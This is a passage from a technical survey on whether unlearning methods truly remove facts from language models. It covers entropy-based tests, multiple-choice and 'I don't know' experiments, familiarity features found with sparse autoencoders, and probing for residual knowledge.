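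$$H_\theta(Y \mid X, R;\ D) \approx H_\theta(Y \mid X, R;\ D \setminus F)$$

The unlearned model should be as uncertain as one that was never taught the fact. They also expect refusal to be its most probable response, because a chat model that does not hallucinate will refuse when it lacks an answer.

They argue that obfuscation should fail this test because it only moves probability from "Brno" to a few wrong answers such as "Ostrava", so entropy stays below the level of a model that was never taught the answer. The model may also answer "Brno" again when a question rules out the wrong answers it learned.

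The definition is incomplete because entropy depends on how evenly a model spreads its probability, but not on which answer gets the most. A model that gives "Brno" 0.6 and "Prague" 0.1 has the same entropy as a model with those two figures swapped, though only the first seems to encode that Marta was born in Brno.

The definition is also difficult to apply, because Sun and colleagues worked with ten real people from WPU and had no never-taught model for comparison. They used the maximum entropy as their target, which means equal probability for every option. A never-taught model would often favor some options, since a man called Wilhelm is more likely to come from Germany than from Peru. If it gave one of five options a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.15 each, its entropy would be about 1.50 nats, below the maximum of 1.61.

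### How DF-MCQ works

Sun and colleagues propose a method called DF-MCQ, short for distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions. A language model writes 20 passages about the person and turns them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Nobody has to mark the right answers, because training pushes the model towards giving every option the same probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unlearn}} = \sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P_\theta(c \mid x_i)\ \|\ U(c)\big]$$

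Here $c$ is an option letter, $U$ gives each of the $C$ letters a probability of $1/C$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first distribution is from the second. A second term uses questions about 100 celebrities to keep the model's other predictions close to those of the original model, $\theta_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P_\theta(c \mid x_j)\ \|\ P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x_j)\big]$$

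The full loss is the sum of the two. Expanding the first term gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P_\theta\ \|\ U\big] = \ln C - H_\theta$$

so minimizing it is the same as maximizing entropy over the letters. DF-MCQ therefore trains directly for the quantity that Sun and colleagues later use to judge it. High entropy on new multiple-choice questions shows that the training generalizes to other questions about the same person, but it is not independent evidence that the facts are gone.

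Sun and colleagues mainly compare their method with WHP+, the refined form of name substitution from *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*. WHP+ trains the model on passages that the original model wrote about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. Sun and colleagues also tried NPO, but left it out of the later tests because it did too much damage to answers about other people.

They wrote new closed questions for the ten people. Each multiple-choice question has five options, including the right answer and one wrong answer taken from the WHP+ training passages. The last column below covers questions on neighboring facts, which the model should still be able to answer.

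| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Refusal rate, open questions | Multiple-choice accuracy | Multiple-choice entropy | Accuracy on neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 74.26% | 0.18 | 76.73% |
| WHP+ | 9.23% | 36.73% | 1.10 | 73.08% |
| DF-MCQ | 92.72% | 18.86% | 1.61 | 63.19% |

When asked where the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi was born, the WHP+ model answered New York City, while the DF-MCQ model replied that it couldn't find any information on him. The WHP+ model also placed Rantzau, the German village where Wattenbach was born, in the state of New York.

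DF-MCQ's refusals are surprising because its training questions call only for option letters, never for "I don't know". Perhaps Llama had already learned to say this about unfamiliar names, and evening out its probabilities across the options made it treat the targeted names as unfamiliar. Qwen2.5 also refused, 88.17% of the time, though Sun and colleagues had to train more of its parameters to get this result.

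### Whether DF-MCQ removes the facts

The refusal rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sun and colleagues tuned their method to produce refusals. After each pass through the training data, they asked the model to write a passage about the person and adjusted the learning rate so that it would refuse. For WHP+ and NPO they followed the existing implementations, so the contrast between 92.72% and 9.23% compares a method tuned for refusal with one that was not. The result still shows that some learning rate produces refusals without any refusals in the training data.

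The multiple-choice comparison also has problems. WHP+ scored 16.7 points above guessing, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that the knowledge remains. But they unlearned the ten people in five pairs, and one pair accounts for about 60% of that excess. On this pair, WHP+ scored 71.79%, while the original model scored only 48.72%. Retained knowledge can't explain the increase, so something else must have raised the score, such as wrong options becoming easier to reject. On the other four pairs, WHP+ averaged 28%, which a model never taught about these people might reach by making sensible guesses from their names.

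DF-MCQ's accuracy of 18.86% is close to the 20% expected from guessing. However, the method also lowered accuracy on neighboring facts by 13.5 points, compared with 3.7 for WHP+.

The yes-or-no questions are more interesting. For each fact, Sun and colleagues asked about the true answer, about false answers that appear in the WHP+ training passages, and about false answers that do not. They added an instruction to answer yes or no, since the DF-MCQ model would otherwise tend to refuse. The correct reply to a false answer is always no, so subtracting the published accuracy from 100% shows how often each model said yes:

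| Model | Yes to true answers | Yes to false answers from WHP+ training | Yes to other false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 30.4% | 47.7% |
| WHP+ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DF-MCQ | 77.6% | 58.1% | 65.5% |

The WHP+ model answered yes to every question about the forgotten people, so its perfect score on true answers is not evidence that it remembered the facts. It did not always answer yes to questions about other people. Across training settings, the model answered yes more often when WHP+ hid the facts better on open questions (a correlation of 0.84).

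The DF-MCQ model still answered yes to true answers more often than to false ones, by 19.5 and 12.1 points, compared with 69.6 and 52.3 points for the original model. On this measure, DF-MCQ left about a quarter of the model's ability to tell true from false, while WHP+, which supposedly only hides facts, left none.

Some of this gap could be chance. Only 23 questions have true answers, so the 77.6% has a standard error of about 9 points.

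Sun and colleagues explain the model's behavior differently, as close to random guessing apart from unavoidable priors, such as a name that suggests a nationality. A model with no information about Wattenbach could still favor Rantzau over New York. In a second test, which supports this explanation, they replaced the false answers with wrong options from DF-MCQ's training questions. The model answered yes to 74.5% of these, only 3.1 points below its rate for true answers. The wrong options were written as alternatives to the right answer, so they were probably more plausible than details taken from other people's lives. With a new set of false answers from outside the training questions, the gap was 8.2 points.

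Priors are a plausible explanation, but this needs a direct test. One could ask the same questions of a model that was never taught the removed facts, or ask the unlearned model about invented people with similar names. If the unlearned model answered yes to "Was Wilhelm Wattenbach born in Rantzau?" more often than to the same question about an invented Wilhelm, the difference would suggest residual knowledge.

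High entropy doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. The DF-MCQ model's entropy on true answers was 0.65 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69, but a model that always gave the right reply a probability of 0.51 would have an entropy of 0.69 and perfect accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also argue that removal is the easiest way for a model to flatten its choices, since the option letters take up nearly all of its probability. But it may be just as easy for the model to learn to spread probability evenly whenever one of these names appears and leave the facts in place, which would be suppression. Answers to questions can't distinguish suppression from removal, and Sun and colleagues used no other kind of test. Their results show that DF-MCQ makes the facts hard to get at with such questions, which is useful but falls short of removal.

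### Offering "I don't know" as an option

A multiple-choice question can also include "I don't know" as an option. Gu and colleagues added it as a fifth option, E, to WMDP's biology questions. NPO raised the share of questions on which their 8-billion-parameter model chose E from 12.14% to 71.01%. Taken at face value, these choices show that the model recognized its ignorance on most of the questions, but it refused only 0.21% of the open-ended ones.

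Gu and colleagues then replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. The NPO model still chose it 71.12% of the time, because it was choosing the last option regardless of the text. The original model's choices depended more on the text. It chose "I don't know" on 12.14% of questions and the irrelevant sentence on 2.36%.

"I don't know" training made this same model refuse open questions more often but choose the "I don't know" option slightly less often, 9.77% of the time. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the effect of such training is limited to the question format it used.

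In another test, Gu and colleagues moved the extra option to a random position in each question. A model that chose at random among five options would pick the extra one 20% of the time.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| "I don't know" training | 22.36% | 19.61% |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% |
| Gradient difference | 19.71% | 17.88% |
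| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |

These figures probably come from Zephyr-7B, so they are not an exact before-and-after comparison with the 71%. Every unlearned model chose the irrelevant sentence nearly as often as "I don't know". With over a thousand questions, sampling error alone could produce NPO's difference of 1.6 points. Only the original model in the table, from which no knowledge had been removed, clearly responded to the meaning of the option.

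Small changes in format also had large effects. Gu and colleagues varied line breaks, capital letters and option labels, and measured how often the models chose "I don't know". The standard deviation of that rate across formats was 1.12 points for the original Zephyr model, 12.13 after RMU, and 22.67 after RMU followed by "I don't know" training.

To explain NPO's behavior, the researchers looked at the first token of each reply, which determines the choice. They calculated its entropy over the model's entire vocabulary and found it extremely low after gradient ascent or NPO. These models put nearly all their probability on one token, which was often rare or irrelevant. Because probabilities must sum to one, a model can make the right answer less likely by making unrelated tokens more likely, and the training objective rewards this.

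Fan and colleagues found a matching pattern in Llama 3. NPO pushed the scores of all four option letters down to similar low values, well below those of the tokens that begin the model's garbled replies. The model chose wrongly because NPO had suppressed all the options. RMU kept the scores closer to their original levels but changed how the letters ranked.

This complicates using entropy as a sign of ignorance. Suppose an NPO model gives each of four letters a probability of 0.001 and a meaningless token 0.996. Its entropy over the full vocabulary is about 0.03 nats, which suggests near certainty. If an evaluator keeps only the four letters and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, as Sun and colleagues do with their options, the entropy is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options, which suggests complete ignorance. DF-MCQ largely avoids this problem because nearly all its probability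 stays on the letters. Even so, an evaluator who compares methods by entropy should report both figures.

### Working out a forgotten fact from related ones

A model may deny a fact under every form of direct question and still supply enough related facts for someone to work it out. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mount Fuji. Unlearning might remove the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but leave the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

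They tested this with facts from YAGO3-10, a large database built partly from Wikipedia. For each of two models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, they chose 200 facts that the model already knew. After unlearning, they asked the model whether related facts were true, with yes, no and unknown as the possible answers. They accepted a related fact if the model preferred yes and the entropy across the three answers was at most 1 bit. They then kept the accepted facts that formed chains of up to three steps between the two entities in the forgotten fact.

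Before relying on these entropies, they checked whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Llama 3's probabilities were off by 47.5 percentage points on average, and a simple rescaling reduced the average error to 3.1 points.

A stronger language model then scored, from 0 to 5, how well the accepted facts supported the forgotten one. If $s$ is this score before unlearning and $s'$ the score afterwards, the effectiveness of unlearning is the average relative drop:

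$$\mathrm{UES} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{s - s'}{s}\right]$$

A value of 1 means nobody can infer the fact any more, and 0 means unlearning made no difference. Wei and colleagues also calculated a version that uses only the model's direct answer about the forgotten fact.

In most of the tests, counting related facts reduced the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20%. For one version of NPO on Llama 3, it lowered the score from 0.690 to 0.585 when unlearning used the same question format as the test. When unlearning used ordinary sentences instead, the direct score was only 0.181, and counting related facts lowered it to 0.010. The format of the training data therefore affected the score more than counting related facts did.

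Blocking the inferences can also change a model's answers about other facts. A form of gradient difference scored 0.904 on Llama 3 even with related facts included, but the model gave the same answer as before to only 17.5% of questions about nearby facts that had no bearing on the forgotten one.

Three doctoral students rated 50 cases to check the scoring model, and their ratings correlated strongly with its scores. The model sometimes scored cases higher than the students did when there were 50 to 100 related facts to search through, and lower when it missed a chain of several steps.

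However, some of the inferences are closer to guesses. In one example, the forgotten fact is that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The unlearned model had become uncertain of this, but it still answered that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The scoring model inferred the forgotten fact from these two answers, although the firm's link to the building's owner doesn't establish that the firm designed the building.

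A successful inference also doesn't show that the unlearned model has kept the forgotten fact. The scoring model draws the conclusion, and the unlearned model may never combine the pieces. The scoring model could draw the same conclusion from the answers of a model that was taught about Mount Fuji's crater but never taught that Mount Fuji is a volcano. Wei and colleagues did not test such a model, so their scores can't separate traces of the forgotten fact from what can be inferred from the retain set. Only the traces count as a failure under the strict definition of unlearning, but a safety team that wants the information out of reach would count both, and would have to add the related facts to the forget set.

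## How a model internally marks a subject as known or unknown

DF-MCQ may have produced refusals by making Llama represent the targeted names as unfamiliar. Other unlearning methods may leave a name represented as familiar, so the model makes up an answer. To test this, researchers have to examine hidden states as well as answers.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers usually can't interpret the numbers in a hidden state one by one. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that translates them into a much longer list whose entries are easier to interpret. From a hidden state $x$, it computes

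$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(xW_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = a(x)\,W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

JumpReLU replaces every value below a learned threshold with zero and leaves the others alone. Each entry of $a(x)$ is a *feature*, and a feature fires when its value is above zero. Every feature has its own direction, a row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and the second equation rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the directions of the features that fired. Training minimizes

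$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|a(x)\|_0$$

The first term of the autoencoder's training loss penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the number of features that fire, so the autoencoder learns to describe each hidden state with only a few. Researchers then infer what a feature represents from the texts on which it fires.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that indicate whether a model knows about a subject. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and had two Gemma 2 models complete facts about each one. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They recorded which features fired on the last token of each name.

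If feature $j$ fires on a share $r_j^{\mathrm{known}}$ of the known names and a share $r_j^{\mathrm{unknown}}$ of the unknown ones, its *recognition score*, as later work calls it, is

$$s_j = r_j^{\mathrm{known}} - r_j^{\mathrm{unknown}}$$

A feature that fires on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown names scores 0.85. A good detector of unknown names scores close to −1. To find features that work for every type of subject, Ferrando and colleagues ranked each feature by its weakest result across the four types. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers.

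The top feature for unknown names fires on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while the top feature for known names fires on Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features fired more often and the known-name features less often. The songs are a useful check because they were probably absent from the training data, whereas a model can get two facts wrong about a subject that appears there many times.

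To find out whether the features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues *steered* the model, which means adding a feature's direction $d$ to the hidden state as the model runs:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

The chat version of the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects when the unknown-name direction was added. Changing the weights so that no layer could write along this direction sharply reduced refusals. In one example, adding the known-name direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The autoencoders came from the base version of Gemma, before any chat training, so chat training seems to have taught the model to refuse by building on a signal it already had.

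Steering had less influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a player or film, it leaned towards yes even for unknown subjects, and steering shifted its answer only slightly. A model can evidently decline to answer a question about a name and still be inclined to say it knows the name. This may partly explain why so many refusals in Gu and colleagues' experiments did not hold up when the model was asked a second question.

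### From an unfamiliar name to a refusal

Circuit tracing, which estimates how features influence one another on the way to an answer, suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refuses by default. In this account, any question in chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, and unfamiliar names strengthen their activation. Features for known subjects suppress this group, which lets the model answer.

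The model answers "basketball" when asked in a chat which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, it apologizes and replies that it has no record of him. But when it only has to continue a sentence about Batkin, outside the chat format, it names pickleball as his sport. Artificially activating the known-subject features in the chat about Batkin also makes the model name a sport, apparently at random.

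In the reverse experiment, however, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated several known-subject features, and this was enough to stop the model from declining to answer, even though it lacked the correct title. Suppressing those features eventually made it decline. Something similar may happen after unlearning.

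### Whether models normally rely on these features

Ferrando and colleagues also used strong interventions. The vectors they added were about twice as long as the hidden state itself, and a push of that size may set off processes that play no part in ordinary refusals. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore repeated the test with values that the features take naturally. They paired questions about known and unknown subjects, copied a feature's value from the unknown subject's question into the known subject's, and measured how much of the normal difference in refusals this reproduced:

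$$\rho_{\mathrm{install}} = \frac{\text{refusal rate (known, value copied)} - \text{refusal rate (known)}}{\text{refusal rate (unknown)} - \text{refusal rate (known)}}$$

Suppose a model refuses 10% of questions about known subjects and 60% about unknown ones. If copying the value raises the refusal rate for known subjects to 15%, $\rho_{\mathrm{install}}$ is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1.

Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect, but copying natural values of either feature transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The same test detected an effect for a direction linked to refusing instructions, so it can find such effects when they exist.

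They also tried a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown subjects. In Llama, copying its value from unknown to known subjects had a strong effect on refusals, but copying in the other direction had a weak one. In Gemma, the pattern was reversed. Familiarity probably influences refusals through several features, and one that tracks familiarity well may have little effect by itself. A researcher who finds such a feature inactive in an unlearned model has learned something about how the model represents the name, but can't assume that the inactivity explains the model's answer.

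The signal can also be present in models that almost never refuse to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a family of Polish models on famous, obscure and invented athletes. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from hidden states, separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet the models gave confident biographies of invented athletes, and an audit of 2,520 answers found only two refusals and one hedged reply.

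The prompts did not prevent refusals. Given the same questions, Gemma-4-12B consistently refused to answer those about 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found the same split between representation and behavior in twelve models from four families. Probes could distinguish real names from invented ones in every family before the model began its answer, but only Gemma-4-12B refused without intervention. Steering this model along a familiarity direction could raise its refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100% or lower its rate on unknown names from 73% to zero. To refuse, a model thus needs both an internal signal that the name is unfamiliar and training to refuse when it is.

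### What gradient ascent does to the features

In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) used recognition scores to examine models after unlearning. They selected 20 famous people from RWKU and ran gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 in three ways: on texts about the person, on the person's full name, and on only the last token of the name.

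Training continued until the forget score, the share of questions for which the model's output contained the right answer, reached 0%. If it never did, they used the model after 200 passes. They then measured the features as follows:

1. They ran the names of known people and invented TOFU authors through the original model and computed a recognition score for every feature.
2. In each layer, they selected the five features with the highest scores as "known" and the five with the lowest as "unknown".
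3. They gave each unlearned model the 20 forgotten names and recorded how often the selected features fired.

Gradient ascent made the features that mark a name as known fire somewhat less often on the forgotten names, but it did not make those that mark a name as unknown fire more often.

Yamashita and colleagues also estimated how much subject-related content remained in the hidden state. They took the hidden state at the last token of the name, used the model's token embeddings to convert it into a ranking of the vocabulary, and kept the top 50 tokens. If $A$ is the set of words in RWKU's passages about the person, leaving out common function words and word fragments, the *attribute rate* is

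$$\text{attribute rate} = \frac{|\mathrm{Top}_{50} \cap A|}{50}$$

If ten of the top 50 tokens for Stephen King appeared in passages about him (such as "horror" and "novel"), the rate would be 0.2. All three versions of gradient ascent left the rate almost unchanged. Models trained to give no right answers about these people still associated their names with mostly the same words.

This is good evidence that gradient ascent does not make a famous name unfamiliar, at least in this model, but weaker evidence about what the models still knew. A model can associate Stephen King with "horror" without being able to state any fact about him, and Yamashita and colleagues did not report the rate for a model that was never taught the removed knowledge. Finding the removed facts requires probes trained for that purpose.

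The models were also extreme cases. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that pushing gradient ascent this far badly damages other knowledge, so many of the models may have been writing gibberish rather than fluent false answers. The autoencoders had been fitted to Llama before unlearning, so a feature may no longer represent the same thing if unlearning moved the hidden states far enough.

### Training a known name to look unknown

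Yamashita and colleagues propose changing the features directly. Their method treats features with recognition scores above 0.4 as known ($K$) and those below −0.4 as unknown ($U$). For each layer, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j \in K} \max(z_j + c,\ 0) + \sum_{j \in U} \max(-z_j + c,\ 0)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value at the last token of the name, before the autoencoder applies its threshold, and $c$ is set to 1. A known feature adds 4 to the loss when its value is 3 and nothing once its value falls to −1. An unknown feature stops adding to the loss when its value reaches 1. Unlike gradient ascent, the method has a definite endpoint. Training every layer at once was unstable, so the method updates randomly chosen layers one after another.

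They compared methods on 100 people, this time stopping each method before it lowered the retain score by more than 10%:

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Gradient ascent, best version | 65.5 | 83.8 |
| NPO, best version | 69.3 | 83.7 |
| RMU, best version | 56.9 | 83.8 |
| Feature-based method | 46.8 | 83.5 |

On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the new method lowered the forget score from 80.1 to 57.1, while no other method got it below 71.6. The new method therefore makes models forget more than other methods do, with similar damage to other knowledge, but the models still answered about half of the questions correctly. Prompts designed to draw out the facts succeeded 56.3% of the time on Llama.

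The method also raised the unknown features and lowered the known ones, as expected, since it trains the model to do this. The attribute rate is a more independent check, and it fell substantially in the middle and later layers.

Yamashita and colleagues call the result genuine forgetting. Their argument depends on using unfamiliar names as a stand-in for a never-taught model. If $\phi$ replaces the target's name with an invented one, such as "Jaime Vasquez", they assume that

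$$\text{hidden state}_{\text{never-taught}}(x) \simeq \text{hidden state}_{\text{original}}(\phi(x))$$

"Who's Harry Potter" rests on a similar substitution, applied to output probabilities. Yamashita and colleagues concede that the stand-in doesn't rigorously reproduce a never-taught model, and there are several reasons why the two could differ:

- They define the forget set as the texts that contain the person's name. A model trained without these texts could still read about a novelist's books and characters elsewhere, and might find the name partly familiar as a result.
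- Familiarity can be a matter of degree. In the Polish-adapted models that Brzezinka tested, the familiarity score rose with the popularity of a subject's Wikipedia page, so training a name to look completely unknown could overshoot.
- Famous people and TOFU's invented authors may have different kinds of names. Some features with high recognition scores could reflect this difference instead of what the model knows.

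The stand-in is also unsuitable when the developer wants to remove only a single fact. Suppose a training corpus says a lot about Marta Zelinek, and the developer wants to remove only her birthplace. A never-taught model would still learn her name and everything else the corpus says about her, so its known features should fire. An unlearned model that marked her as unknown would have lost too much.

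### A possible explanation for confabulation

Together, these findings suggest why unlearned models so often invent answers. Unlearning makes the right answer improbable but leaves the name looking familiar. Because the name doesn't activate the signal that normally leads to "I don't know", the model goes on to answer and produces something else that sounds plausible. The evidence for each step varies:

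| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models represent whether a name is familiar | Features and probes in several model families | Shown |
| This signal can turn refusals on and off | Steering by Ferrando and colleagues and by Brzezinka | Shown for steering; Che and Li found small effects for single features at natural values |
| Unlearning fails to make the name look unfamiliar | Yamashita and colleagues' tests of gradient ascent | Shown for 20 people, in heavily trained models |
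| The missing signal causes the invented answers | No direct test | Inferred |

A direct test would take an unlearned model that confabulates, raise its unfamiliar-name signal to the level that invented names produce, and count refusals. Yamashita and colleagues came close to this test with a method that raises unfamiliar-name features, but they counted correct answers rather than refusals. They describe their model's text about Stephen King as fluent and coherent, but that description could fit either an invented biography or an admission of ignorance.

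This explanation applies only to models that normally refuse when a name is unfamiliar, which the Polish models did not do. The original Zephyr model that Gu and colleagues tested also hardly ever refused, so Zephyr's made-up answers after RMU need no special explanation. The missing signal is a more plausible explanation for chat models such as Gemma and Claude, which have learned to decline questions about unfamiliar people.

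### Recognizing a subject without knowing the fact

Even in those models, a familiarity signal may not separate right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, not whether the resulting answer is true. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may use this association to say correctly that he worked there, or wrongly that he was born there.

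The researchers collected Llama 3's answers to 12,293 factual questions and sorted the wrong ones by how much they depended on the subject. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and recorded how far its predictions shifted. They called an error *associated* if the shift was larger than the average for right answers, and *unassociated* if it was smaller. An unassociated error is more like a blind guess, such as "Portland" for the birthplace of a woman the model has no information about. Llama 3 gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

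They then trained probes to tell right answers from errors. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen error, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probe reached 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.69 for associated ones. This gap arises partly because the errors were sorted by their dependence on the name. But corrupting the hidden states at the name and at the end of the question, which played no part in the sorting, also affected associated errors and right answers similarly.

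Refusal training had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had originally answered correctly. Training it to refuse questions with associated errors instead raised refusals of such questions to only 33%.

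Ferrando and colleagues did find a separate feature that predicts whether Gemma's answer will be right, with an AUROC of 0.73. The results are compatible because the feature may mostly detect blind guesses, which the study did not separate from associated errors.

Associated errors are most common for popular subjects, and RWKU's targets are famous people. If unlearning leaves the associations in place, as the attribute rates suggest, many of the invented answers could be associated errors, in which the model recalls something real about the person but gives it in answer to the wrong question. Cheang and colleagues did not test unlearned models, but their results suggest that it would be harder to teach such a model to refuse questions about these targets than questions about people it never learned about, and that probes would have trouble telling its invented answers from its correct ones.

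### When knowledge changes but the feeling of knowing does not

Psychologists use the term *feeling of knowing* for a person's sense that they could answer a question, before they have recalled the answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, define a counterpart for models without implying that models have subjective experience. They ask a model if it can answer a question correctly and compute

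$$J(q) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid q)}{P(\text{yes} \mid q) + P(\text{no} \mid q)}$$

They then checked whether this judgment stays reliable when a model's knowledge changes. Fine-tuning on new facts made all seven models more accurate, but in six of them $J$ became worse at separating the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't. In the worst case, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while the AUROC of $J$ fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to guessing. Further training on the judgment itself restored $J$'s ability to separate the two kinds of question.

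The same happened, to a smaller extent, with MEMIT, which edits chosen facts directly in a model's weights. Accuracy on 200 edited facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, and the AUROC of $J$ on them fell from 0.594 to 0.553.

The facts and the judgment may also depend on different parts of the model. Fu and colleagues corrupted the subject's name in a question, then restored the hidden states one layer at a time. The judgment recovered most when they restored layers about two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas earlier work had located factual associations about one-third of the way through. Changing the layers that hold a fact could therefore leave the layers used for the judgment mostly intact.

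These experiments added or changed facts but did not remove any. If removal works the same way, an unlearned model could still classify questions about Marta Zelinek as answerable after it has lost the answers.

Fu and colleagues' experiments with hints suggest what might sustain such a mistake. They put short texts in front of 1,460 questions, after removing any that contained the right answer:

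| Text before the question | Average $J$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Related but false sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

False sentences about the right subject made the model much more confident and slightly less accurate. In another test, Fu and colleagues selected 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. The average $J$ was 0.41 on questions where its wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 on questions where it nearly always gave the same wrong answer.

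The subject-related words that gradient ascent leaves in a model's hidden states might act like these hints, making a question seem answerable after the answer is gone. But the hints were part of the prompt, while the leftover associations are inside the model, so they may not have the same effect. Fu and colleagues also ran the hint experiments on a model they had trained to judge its own knowledge and did not compare it with the original model, so ordinary chat models may respond less strongly to hints.

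## Residual knowledge found by probes and relearning

Researchers test whether an unlearned model still holds a fact by reading its hidden states, or by training it a little more and seeing whether the fact comes back.

Probing hidden states can detect residual knowledge only if the model retrieves the fact while processing the question, in a form the researcher can decode. Retraining is evidence of residual knowledge only if it undoes suppression without teaching the fact again.

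### Probing for a birthplace

Suppose a model learned about several hundred invented novelists, each born in Brno or Ostrava, and then unlearned Marta Zelinek and 50 others. A linear probe for birthplaces works like this:

1. Give the unlearned model the words "[name] was born in" for 200 novelists from the retain set.
2. Record the hidden state $h$ at the last token, at one chosen layer.
3. Fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the formula below gives nearly 1 for novelists born in Brno and nearly 0 for the rest.
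4. Apply the finished probe to Marta and the other forgotten novelists.

$$p(\text{Brno}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Step 3 has to leave out the forgotten novelists. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, far more than there are novelists, so a probe trained on all 200 could almost always sort them perfectly, even if their labels were random. Only its accuracy on people it wasn't trained on shows that it has found how the model represents birthplaces.

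A person's name can also hint at their birthplace. If the same procedure identifies 60% of the birthplaces when applied to a model that was never taught them, only accuracy above that baseline counts as residual knowledge.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a probe to distinguish texts that the small open model Pythia-70M had memorized from paraphrases it had not. They then deleted the direction $\hat{w}$ that the probe relied on from the model's hidden states at one layer:

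$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

The probe lost most of its signal at that layer, but the model still recited the texts. Its log-probability for them fell by at most 0.116 nats per token, or about an 11% drop in per-token probability.

A failed probe doesn't prove removal either. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes do poorly on RMU models, although some prompts can still draw out the knowledge. RMU scrambles hidden states, so a fact can remain in the weights without reaching the layer the probe reads.

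In February 2024, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues) applied probes to the original "Who's Harry Potter" model. The model's measured familiarity with the books was 77% lower than that of Llama-2, the model it came from. But on easy trivia questions with two options, probes extracted the right answer from both models equally often. The unlearned model also answered such questions nearly as well as Llama-2 when asked directly, so the probes found little knowledge that its answers didn't already show.

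### The logit lens and activation patching

The *logit lens* needs no training. At its last layer, a model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$P_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

If "Brno" ranks near the top at a middle layer but the model replies "I don't know", the later layers have probably suppressed the answer. This interpretation assumes that middle layers encode tokens the same way the last layer does, and unlearning can change that encoding.

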